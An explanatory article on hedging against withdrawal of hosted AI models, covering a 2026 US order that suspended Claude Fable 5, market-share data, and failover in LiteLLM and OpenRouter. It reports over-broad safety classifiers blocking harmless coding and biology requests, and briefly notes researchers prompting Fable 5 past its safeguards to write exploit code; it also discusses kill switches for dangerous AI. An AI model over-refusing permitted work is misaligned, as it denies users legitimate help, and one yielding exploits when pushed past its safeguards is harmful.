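# How businesses and governments hedge against losing access to AI models

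## How AI services are withdrawn and how customers prepare

Many companies and public bodies rent access to large AI models instead of running the models themselves. The model runs on servers owned by its developer or a cloud company, and the customer's software sends it requests over the internet. The company that offers this service is called the provider. Well-known providers include Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini).

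Renting access to a model saves the customer the expense of specialised computers, but the provider can change, restrict or end the service, and a government can order it to do so. A withdrawal is any loss of access to a model that the customer did not choose. A hedge is a measure the customer takes beforehand to limit the damage. Withdrawals became an urgent concern for many firms in June 2026, when an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer. Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* described large European companies rushing to split their work among several providers.

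### What happens when an application calls a hosted model

An application uses a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), a published format in which one program sends requests to another. Anthropic's *API overview* describes how this works for Claude. The customer's program sends Anthropic a web request containing the name of the model, the text to work on, a few settings, and a secret key or short-lived token that identifies the customer. Anthropic's servers check the key or token, match it to an organisation, run the model and return the answer.

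The model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, stay on the provider's machines. The provider can therefore end the service without changing anything on the customer's computers, by canceling the key, removing the customer's permission, or refusing requests for that model. The customer's application then gets an error in response to requests that previously worked.

Error codes help customers tell a withdrawal from a short outage. In Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, code 401 covers a revoked or expired key, 403 a key without permission for the request, and 404 something the server cannot find. These errors persist, however often the request is repeated, until somebody changes the account, the request or the provider's decision. Codes 500 and 529 indicate an internal fault and an overloaded service. In such an outage the same request eventually succeeds, and Anthropic's client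 software repeats it automatically, twice by default, with a growing pause between attempts.

Error code 429 usually means that a customer has sent too many requests in a short time, but it also appears when a customer has reached a monthly spending cap. In that case, the error continues until access resumes.

The developer and the provider can also be different companies. Anthropic operates the Claude service on Microsoft's cloud, while Amazon operates the one on Bedrock. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, partners such as Amazon set their own retirement dates, so a version can remain available on one service for a while after another has retired it. Access to the same model through a second service is therefore a small hedge against a retirement date, but it probably helps little if the developer or a government decides to end access for everyone.

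### Seven kinds of withdrawal

- Model retirement is the scheduled end of service for a version, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, two months after telling its users.
- A provider can change its usage policy in a way that a customer cannot accept. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 over Anthropic's rules on keeping customer data, according to Huxiu's *AI大厂进入相互设防阶段* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.
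- New safety filters can block uses that customers relied on. Fable 5 came with classifiers, programs that sort requests by topic, and these diverted questions touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts.
- A provider can drop one customer. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company intended to stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool.
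- A provider can exclude a country or a class of owner. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred firms more than 50% owned by companies based in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those firms operate.
- A government can order a provider to cut access, as the US government did with Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 in June 2026.
- A supplier can run out of money. The Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called "Ed" in March 2024 and lost it by July, when the company behind it, AllHere Education, had furloughed most of its staff, as IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* relates.

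Some of these examples fit their category loosely. OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended access past the proposed date and, as Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported, reached a new agreement in December 2026. Microsoft could still have used Fable 5. The obstacle was a rule requiring Anthropic to keep customer data for 30 days, which Anthropic had attached to the model at its launch a day earlier, so Microsoft was giving up a new product more than losing an old one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) nevertheless called the rule a policy change with "real costs for us with customers". AllHere sold a finished chatbot to schools, so its collapse is weak evidence about how a large model developer's failure would unfold.

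Customers may not notice filters. When a classifier diverts a request to a weaker model, the customer still receives an answer, so software that checks only for error codes will not detect the switch. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. Access can also depend on who is asking and for what purpose. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists two access tiers for cybersecurity work, both open only to approved defenders. A firm outside such a scheme may have a working account but be unable to do the same work as an approved competitor.

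Rationing falls between an outage and a withdrawal. Huxiu, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that around March 2026 Google could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, and limited what it sold. Meta kept its access but could not expand it as planned, and retrying would not have changed that.

The differences that matter most to a customer who wants to prepare are how much warning these events give and how many alternatives they remove at once. Providers normally announce a retirement date in advance, but the June order took effect immediately. It left Anthropic's other models running, so a customer could fall back on an older Claude, whereas an ownership rule removes everything the provider sells. The worst case is a common shock, a single event that removes several alternatives that were supposed to be independent. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6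 at the government's request in the same month as the order. No customer lost a working service through that delay, but it shows one government influencing two large providers within weeks.

### Four ways to prepare

The most direct hedge is a routing layer, which is software that sends each of an application's requests to one of several models. If one model becomes unavailable, the layer can automatically redirect requests to another, which engineers call failover. TechTarget's *7 best practices to avoid AI vendor lock-in* explains that each provider has its own API, so a program written for one needs recoding for the next. A routing layer, sometimes sold as an AI gateway, handles the translation between APIs in one place.

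Two models can behave differently even when software translates requests from one's format to the other's. Even within one provider's range, a newer model can reject requests that an older one accepted. Claude models from version 4.7 on return an error if the program sets "temperature", a number that controls randomness, to anything but its default. Differences in the answers are harder to catch. OpenAI tells customers facing a model's retirement to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost before they move. The switching cost is the money, time and lost quality that such a move involves, and a customer who has not tested in advance incurs it during an emergency.

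Contract terms are the second hedge. A customer can negotiate a period of notice, a right to take its data away, or a promise of continued service. These terms give the customer time and sometimes compensation, but they cannot supply a substitute model, and TechTarget acknowledges that exit clauses may not prevent disruption. OpenAI said that it was giving Cursor "the maximum notice provided by our contract", a period Cursor could use to find a replacement. A provider may also reserve the right to shorten the notice, as OpenAI does for safety or compliance reasons.

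A customer can instead self-host a model, which means running it on hardware the customer owns or controls. This is possible with open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. A self-hosted copy has no retirement date unless the customer sets one. The customer has to provide the hardware and staff, and usually accepts a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than one year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking.

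Self-hosting also leaves the customer dependent on somebody to publish the next model, because a downloaded model keeps working but does not improve. American developers still publish some open models. Siemens told Reuters that it uses Nvidia's Nemotron, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records new open-weight releases from OpenAI. Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, therefore overstated the problem when he complained to Reuters that American developers had moved to closed models and that only Chinese open ones remained, but his worry about the supply of new models is reasonable.

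Sovereign AI is a state's effort to secure models, computing power or both under its own jurisdiction. A company benefits if it can use what the state has built or paid for. Companies often use "sovereignty" to mean something else. ChapsVision, a French data-analytics firm, uses it to mean having a credible alternative ready if a key service stops, and Cedrik Neike of Siemens told Reuters that people mistake sovereignty for self-sufficiency. Both descriptions are closer to routing than to a national programme.

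The table shows how well each hedge works against each type of withdrawal. "Yes" means that the customer can probably keep working, "partly" that the hedge softens the loss, and "no" that it does little. The entries are inferred from how each mechanism works, not measured. They assume that the customer has tested its alternative and that a national programme has a usable service running.

| Event | What restores access | Routing | Contract terms | Self-hosting | Sovereign AI |
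|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage (for comparison) | The provider repairs a fault | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Retirement of a version | Usually nothing; the customer moves | Partly: another model answers, differently | Partly: notice | Yes | Partly: a state may retire versions too |
| Change of usage policy | The customer accepts the terms | Yes, if another provider's terms suit | Partly: fixed terms for a period | Yes | Partly: the state sets terms as well |
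| New safety filters | The provider relaxes them or approves the customer | Partly: failover may not notice | Partly: approved access | Yes, if the open model is capable enough | Partly |
| Termination of one customer | A new agreement | Yes | Partly: notice | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusion of a country or owner | A change of ownership or policy | Partly: other providers may exclude the same firms | No | Yes | Yes, for firms the state admits |
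| Government order | The government lifts it | Partly: fails if the order covers several providers | No | Yes, unless the order reaches the customer | Against foreign orders only |
| Insolvency | A buyer continues the service | Yes | No: the other party has no money | Yes | Yes |

The table makes self-hosting, its strongest-looking option, look better than it is, because the columns show whether some model keeps running but not how good that model is or what it costs. A bank that needs a chatbot to sort letters can probably manage with an older open model, but a security firm that bought Fable 5 for its skill with software flaws may find nothing comparable to download. This is one reason Victor Wieczorek of the consultancy GuidePoint Security, in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, suggested a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models, some in the cloud and some on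 the company's premises.

### Who can stop a model

An off switch is the ability of a provider or a government to stop a model from running. It is centralized when one party can stop every copy. Hedging changes who can stop the model.

The provider of a cloud-hosted model can cut off access for one customer or for all of them. Where a partner such as Amazon operates the service, the partner can also refuse requests. A government with authority over either company can order it to cut off access. The law on such orders is less settled than the technical means of carrying them out. Three days after the June order, Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government's use of export-control law was plausible but that the facts remained unclear. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding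 requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

A developer could not carry out such an order for an open-weight model that others have already downloaded, because published weights cannot be recalled (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The company running a copy can turn it off, and so can the cloud company if the machines are rented. A government can order either company to do so, but only if it has jurisdiction over that company and knows that the copy exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists finding the hardware as one of the tasks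 of an emergency shutdown, and treats a rogue system confined to a few easily located data centres as the optimistic case.

A state that runs a model on its own computers controls access to that copy, so a foreign provider cannot end the service by refusing requests, though it can withhold the next version. A state that buys a hosted service from abroad does not gain this control. For companies that use a state's model, the state is the provider and can withdraw the service as any other provider could.

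Some arguments for AI safety start from the possibility that a system already in use turns out to be dangerous and nobody can fix it before it does serious harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore proposes building an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down sufficiently dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. The switch works only if someone can shut down every copy that matters, and the original provider can no longer stop copies that companies or states run themselves.

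## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic supplies models for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either version. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, and Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July.

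### From the order to the restoration

Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It took effect immediately and applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order's wording allowed American users to keep their access, but they lost it too because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. For example, a programmer in Toronto may be using an American firm's API key.

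*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, but the shutdown took longer. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The last reply came at 9:57pm, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. The next attempt returned error code 404 and a message recommending Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Software that treated the error as an ordinary outage and kept retrying would have failed for the rest of the month.

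Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in that group. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5's ordinary customers were still waiting. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

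### Why the Commerce Department acted

Most public detail about the reason for the suspension comes from Anthropic, a party to the dispute. Anthropic says Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. It also says that when it tried the same tasks on other models, less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested reproduced the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the government removed one model for something customers could still do with several others. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

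Anthropic's account became less flattering over time. The company's statement on the night of the order described a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and did not mention the exploit code.

The administration's account is less detailed. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Bove, citing Politico, adds that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He referred questions about the analysis to the department's Center for AI Standards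 and Innovation (CAISI), and would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House (S&P Global, 2026).

That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have thought that the safeguards were strong but the remaining risk was still too high. Outsiders can't judge without seeing its evaluation. The practical difficulty for customers is that only Amazon, Anthropic and the government had seen the report that was the technical trigger, however much weight it carried, so nobody else could have anticipated the order by watching the model's public record.

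### What customers could fall back on

The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so the quickest remedy was to change the model name in each request to Opus 4.8. An unprepared customer could do this within minutes if the name appeared in only one place in the code, but it often appears in several. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, advised them to search aliases, routing rules, fallback settings and test environments for references to the suspended models. An alias is a label such as "latest" that points to whichever model is newest, so a company using one may have adopted Fable 5 without deciding to. The firm also warned that a substitute might need review before use, because a client contract or a sector's regulator could restrict which model handles the data.

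Buying Fable 5 from a second seller gave no protection, because the licence requirement applied to the model regardless of who sold it. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves a notice in which Amazon told users of its Bedrock service that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "for all users in all regions". Google Cloud and Microsoft customers lost access as well. thinkBOLD's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, a small monitoring page that checked every five minutes, listed Fable 5 as offline on Anthropic's own service and on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models with one account. Buying through another company did not delay the return of access much. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records that a tester at the Japanese firm got answers from Fable 5 on Bedrock on 1 July.

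Customers could have kept their applications running by switching to another provider's model, such as GPT-5.5, which remained on sale, or to an open-weight model on their own machines. Neither was a full replacement for customers who had bought Fable 5 because it was better than what they already had.

Routing software that switches between models could have replaced Fable 5 automatically, but there seems to be no public account from a named company of its systems doing so that night. The closest is a notice from LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests on to many models. It had paused Fable 5 and asked customers whose software specified that model to switch manually, suggesting Opus 4.8 or the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stated reason was a usage-policy matter with the upstream provider, so the notice may not concern the government's order. Companies whose software switched smoothly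 had little reason to publicise it, so the lack of public accounts is only weak evidence about how often automatic switching worked.

One Anthropic customer, an American company called Legion LegalTech that builds tools for litigators, sued the US government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), so the order would have affected the company even if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. A company seeking an injunction generally has to show irreparable harm, so the wording partly reflects that legal test.

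Few firms are also likely to have come to depend on a model that had been on sale for only three days. The research company Forrester judged the direct losses limited for this reason. A business that lost Fable 5 on Friday evening could usually go back to whatever it had used that Monday. The same order would have tested customers' hedges much harder if they had spent a year building around the model.

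### The model that came back

Anthropic got Fable 5 back on the market partly by training a new classifier, with the government's involvement, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it does, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

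Fable 5 was already redirecting prompts to Opus 4.8 before the suspension. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found this when they tried to measure the model, and that the fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, was 100%. The July version extended an already broad filter. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions. These complaints are anecdotal, but the ones about coding match the drawback that Anthropic had announced.

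Such blocks can be hard to predict because, according to a later Anthropic help page, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A document that the user never looked at can therefore trigger one. When a company runs Fable 5 in an automated process, some of the work goes to a weaker model, and how much depends on the material being processed. Because the product had changed, a customer who tested Fable 5 on 10 June and reconnected on 1 July without retesting was relying on outdated results.

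Anthropic also limited subscribers' use of Fable 5. Its paid plans included the model for only half of the weekly usage allowance, initially until 7 July, after which further use would cost extra. Anthropic's stated reason was a shortage of computing power, not the settlement with the government. It then postponed the cutoff more than once. Willison connected the extension to 19 July with the public release of a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean that competition improved the terms within two weeks.

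### Whether users left Anthropic

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens (word fragments) each model processes, so its data is one of the few places where a move away from Anthropic might be visible. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on OpenRouter's daily data, concluded that Anthropic had lost 3.1 percentage points of the market in two weeks, and that most of this went to GLM, a model family from the Chinese company Z.ai. The weekly shares below come from the post, and the last column is calculated from them by subtraction.

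| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June | Change, first to last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | −1.5 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | −6.8 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +1.1 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | −3.2 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +2.8 |
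| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% | −0.7 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% | −3.0 |

The 3.1-point figure depends on the starting week. The post uses the week of 9 June as its baseline, when the launch of Fable 5 had already raised Anthropic's share. From the week before the launch, Anthropic's share fell by 1.5 points. DeepSeek, Google and Tencent, which were not subject to the order, each lost at least twice as much. Total traffic grew by about a third over the month, and Anthropic's volume rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion. The figures would be much the same if they came from customers who had never used Fable 5 and kept using older Claude models.

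GLM's rise from nothing is partly a result of how the models were counted. The post's daily table shows GLM-5.1, the older model in the family, processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total. The weekly row appears to count only the newer GLM-5.2. With both included, GLM's share rose from between 1% and 2% to about 7%, which is still a large gain for two weeks.

The timing of the rise in GLM traffic suggests that the release of GLM-5.2 contributed more than the shutdown of Fable 5. Fable 5 disappeared on a Friday night, and if software or developers had moved straight to GLM, traffic to GLM-5.1 should have climbed over the weekend or on Monday. Instead, it stayed below its usual level on all three days. It jumped to 231 billion tokens on Tuesday 16 June, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and to 345 billion on Wednesday, then collapsed as GLM-5.2 replaced it.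 GLM-5.2 was open-weight and cost a tenth as much as Fable 5, so it would probably have drawn users anyway. The absence of Fable 5 may well have helped, since developers had one fewer strong coding model to choose from, but the data cannot separate the two causes.

The movement towards Chinese models began before the suspension. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese open-weight developers had grown from almost nothing to more than half of the traffic it tracked in the twelve months to April 2026. Tunguz, an investor who analyses the same marketplace, put open-weight models of all origins at 69.1% of classifiable tokens before the suspension. The usual explanation is price. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes developers replacing expensive frontier models with cheap open ones for easier tasks, and Digital Today linked the gap between American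 and Chinese usage to several American companies moving away from flat-rate plans.

OpenRouter's own totals are another reason for caution. Digital Today reports that the company counted 47.1 trillion tokens in the week to 15 June, up from 44.6 trillion the week before, while the blog post gives about 29 trillion for nearly the same week. The post counts only the tokens customers send, not the answers, but this may not explain the whole difference. The post's shares for eight developers also add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks, which leaves almost nothing for all the other developers on a marketplace with 446 models.

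Token counts also understate spending on expensive models. Codesota notes that premium developers charge 10 to 30 times more per token, so a company can lose share by volume and keep most of the revenue. A later ranking on OpenRouter's own site has seven Chinese models and no Claude models in its top ten. But the top model is GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three models whose launch the US government had also restricted, so low prices seem to explain the ranking better than government interference does.

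The OpenRouter figures leave out the customers with the most at stake. OpenRouter serves developers who can change models by editing a line of text, and many use it for that reason. Large companies tend to buy from Anthropic directly or through a cloud company, under contracts and after security reviews that make a two-week switch unlikely. The figures would also miss a bank that spent those 18 days deciding to reduce its dependence on Anthropic.

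### GPT-5.6 and the question of a second provider

Customers who turned to OpenAI for its newest model in late June also faced limits that involved the government. OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 family on 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, but only for around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, saying that it had asked for a limited start and that OpenAI had given it the participants' names. According to Fortune (2026), the company called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI released the models widely in July.

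The delay did not take away any model already in use, so a customer with accounts at both companies could keep working with GPT-5.5. But the second account could not provide a model as capable as Fable 5. OpenAI had none on the market before 26 June, and from then until Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the US government was restricting access to both companies' best models. Those five days came close to a common shock at the top of the market, though customers whose work needed only a good model hardly noticed.

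### The legal basis, and the rules by December 2026

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, such as China and Russia. Kessler confirmed that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which helps explain how the order came so quickly.

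It is doubtful whether those powers cover a hosted model. Under export law, the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 involves no such release, because the user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's parameters, design or code. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked it.

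The government's best counterargument is distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. On this view, giving someone enough access to a model amounts to handing over the technology. The essay responds by analogy that existing rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. The analogy is good, though copying a model by questioning it may be easier and far more valuable than reconstructing source code. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for extending a rule about particular countries to every foreigner.

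Legion's lawsuit raised these objections, and members of Congress asked about them in a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Negotiations restored access a week after Legion sued. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that Lutnick's withdrawal letter reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's customers had no part in the talks, and the outcome gave them no protection.

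In November BIS issued a major formal rule that could have replaced the private letters, but it deals mainly with chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that rent substantial computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also deleted the only published control on the weights of advanced AI models, a measure from January 2025 that the administration had never enforced. The regulations therefore appear to contain less on access to hosted models in December than they did in June.

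The November rule still matters to anyone renting a model, because BIS now claims authority over a kind of remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and that it had lobbied for the bill that would have changed this. Now that BIS regulates remote use of chips without waiting for Congress, it will probably find it easier to defend regulating remote use of models.

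The main framework for model releases is an executive order of 2 June, ten days before the Fable 5 order. It allows developers to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release, and explicitly does not create mandatory licensing. Explaining what would happen to a company that declined, Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

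## Routing software that switches between models

A routing layer can replace a withdrawn model within seconds, but only if someone has chosen the replacement beforehand and the rest of the application can work with its answers. The technical switch is fairly easy, and most of the work is in preparing and testing the second model.

LiteLLM and OpenRouter provide such a layer in different ways. LiteLLM is open-source software that a company runs itself, either inside one application or as a gateway, a separate server through which many applications send their requests. OpenRouter runs the gateway for its customers and sells them access to the models.

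### One request through LiteLLM and OpenRouter

Suppose an insurer's software sends the gateway a request to summarize an accident report. The request is in a common format, which the gateway translates for whichever provider receives it. In LiteLLM, the request can carry a label the insurer chose, such as "claims-summary", instead of a model's name. An administrator can then replace the model by editing a settings file, without changing the insurer's software. LiteLLM's *Router* shows how several deployments, each a single model reached through one account, can share one label.

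The gateway first leaves out deployments that cannot handle the request. LiteLLM skips text-only models if the accident report contains a photograph. It can also skip models that accept too little text or run outside the European Union. If the request needs tools, OpenRouter skips companies whose version of a model cannot use them.

The gateway also avoids deployments that have recently failed. OpenRouter tracks error rates and response times, and moves any host with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the queue. LiteLLM uses a circuit breaker, a rule that stops requests to a failing service for a while so that users do not all wait for the same error. LiteLLM calls this pause a cooldown. By default, a single failed call starts a 60-second cooldown, after which the gateway tries the deployment again. This works for a temporary outage, but a withdrawn model will fail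 at each new attempt until somebody removes it from the list.

If the chosen model does not answer, a timeout ends the attempt, and a retry limit sets how many times the gateway tries again. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* gives an example with a 10-second timeout and three retries. A user could wait 40 seconds for all four attempts to fail before the gateway sends the request to the backup model. If the insurer's own software gives up after 30 seconds, it would stop waiting before the gateway tries the backup.

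If the last retry fails, the gateway tries an ordered list of fallback models. LiteLLM allows separate lists for requests that a safety filter rejects, requests that are too long, and all other errors. Before trying a fallback, LiteLLM checks that the caller has permission to use that model and enough budget to pay for it. If not, it skips that model, and the caller may get the original error. Earlier releases did not check permissions, so updating LiteLLM could disable a fallback that used to work. OpenRouter customers put the list in the request itself. OpenRouter goes through the list once and returns the last error if every model fails.

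Finally, the gateway logs how it handled each request. LiteLLM records the requested model and the number of fallbacks tried. OpenRouter returns the name of the model that produced the response and charges that model's price. Somebody has to watch these records, because otherwise an application can run on its backup model for weeks without anyone noticing.

It is less certain that a withdrawal would trigger this process at OpenRouter. Fable 5 returned error code 404 after its suspension. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* states that any error can trigger a fallback by default, such as downtime, rate limits, overlong requests and filtered content. Elsewhere the company says that only certain classes of error do so, and that a malformed request is returned straight to the customer. A 404 for a missing model may or may not trigger a fallback, so customers would need to test it to find out.

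### Routing for price and failover for continuity

Many companies install a gateway to save money, but the settings that save money give little protection against a withdrawal. By default, OpenRouter chooses among companies hosting the same model and weights each by the inverse square of its price. Suppose host A charges $1 per million tokens, B charges $2 and C charges $3, and B has just had an outage. OpenRouter puts B last because of the outage. A gets a weight of 1 and C a weight of 1/9, so A receives about 90% of the requests and C about 10%.

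Routing between hosts of the same model keeps it available when one host breaks down. It doesn't help when a developer or a government withdraws the model from every host, as happened with Fable 5. The customer then needs a list of different models to fall back on. OpenRouter reasonably leaves that list empty by default, because a fallback changes which model answers and only the customer can decide whether that is acceptable. But customers who rely on the default settings are protected only against outages, and may believe they are also protected if the model is withdrawn.

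An application can also route by price across different models, sending simple requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. OpenRouter's automatic mode uses another company's software to pick a model for each prompt. LiteLLM can choose the cheapest deployment, the fastest, or a random one using weights the customer sets.

Spending limits can block a backup when the customer most needs it. If a customer sets a maximum price at OpenRouter and nothing is available below it, the request fails. LiteLLM's budget check similarly blocks callers who have used up their allowance. Other restrictions, even sensible ones such as using only hosts that do not store data, also leave fewer backups to choose from.

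Price routing does help with continuity in one way, because a company knows that a model works if it handles some real requests every day. A backup that has never answered a customer may fail because its key is invalid, its contract is unsigned or nobody has maintained its prompt. LiteLLM's weights allow a compromise. In one of its examples, a deployment with weight 9 receives 90% of requests and another with weight 1 receives the rest. Ten per cent of traffic is probably enough to expose a broken backup, but those requests go to the company's second-choice model.

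### Why the product can fail after a successful switch

The gateway treats a request as successful if the provider returns an answer without an error. OpenRouter acknowledges that the fallback doesn't start when a model returns garbage with a normal status code. The gateway doesn't check the quality of the backup model's answers either, so the insurer's summaries could start leaving out the policy number without any dashboard showing a problem.

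Prompts are the most obvious cause. Developers often refine a production prompt over months through small corrections, each added because a particular model did something wrong. Some of these instructions are useless to another model, and a few may make its answers worse.

Software that reads the answers can also fail. Many applications use agents, programs in which the model takes several steps and calls tools, such as a database search or a payment system. A tool call is a structured message with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard published in November 2024, gives tools a common way to connect. Stacklok's *How to thrive in a multi-model world* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as adopters. A shared standard lets a company keep its tools when it changes models, but it doesn't ensure that the new model will call the right tool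 at the right moment.

Unless the customer asks otherwise, OpenRouter may send a request to a host that does not support every setting in it, so some settings can be lost without warning. If a lost setting specified the format of the answer, the next program in the chain may not be able to read the answer. Nous Research's *Provider Routing*, part of the manual for the open-source agent Hermes, recommends an option that prevents these "silent parameter drops".

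An agent can also lose some of its earlier reasoning when it switches providers in the middle of a task. Some providers return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the application sends it back with the next step so that the model can continue from there. Another provider cannot decrypt it, so LiteLLM removes it when switching, keeping a readable summary in OpenAI's format and nothing in Anthropic's. The new model then has to reason through the step again. This is better than an error, but the agent may repeat work or reverse a decision. Agents may also need backups for more than one model. According to Nous Research's *Provider Runtime*, Hermes can use separate models for reading images, shortening long conversations and saving memories. If a company prepares a backup only for the main model, the agent could keep working but be unable to save memories.

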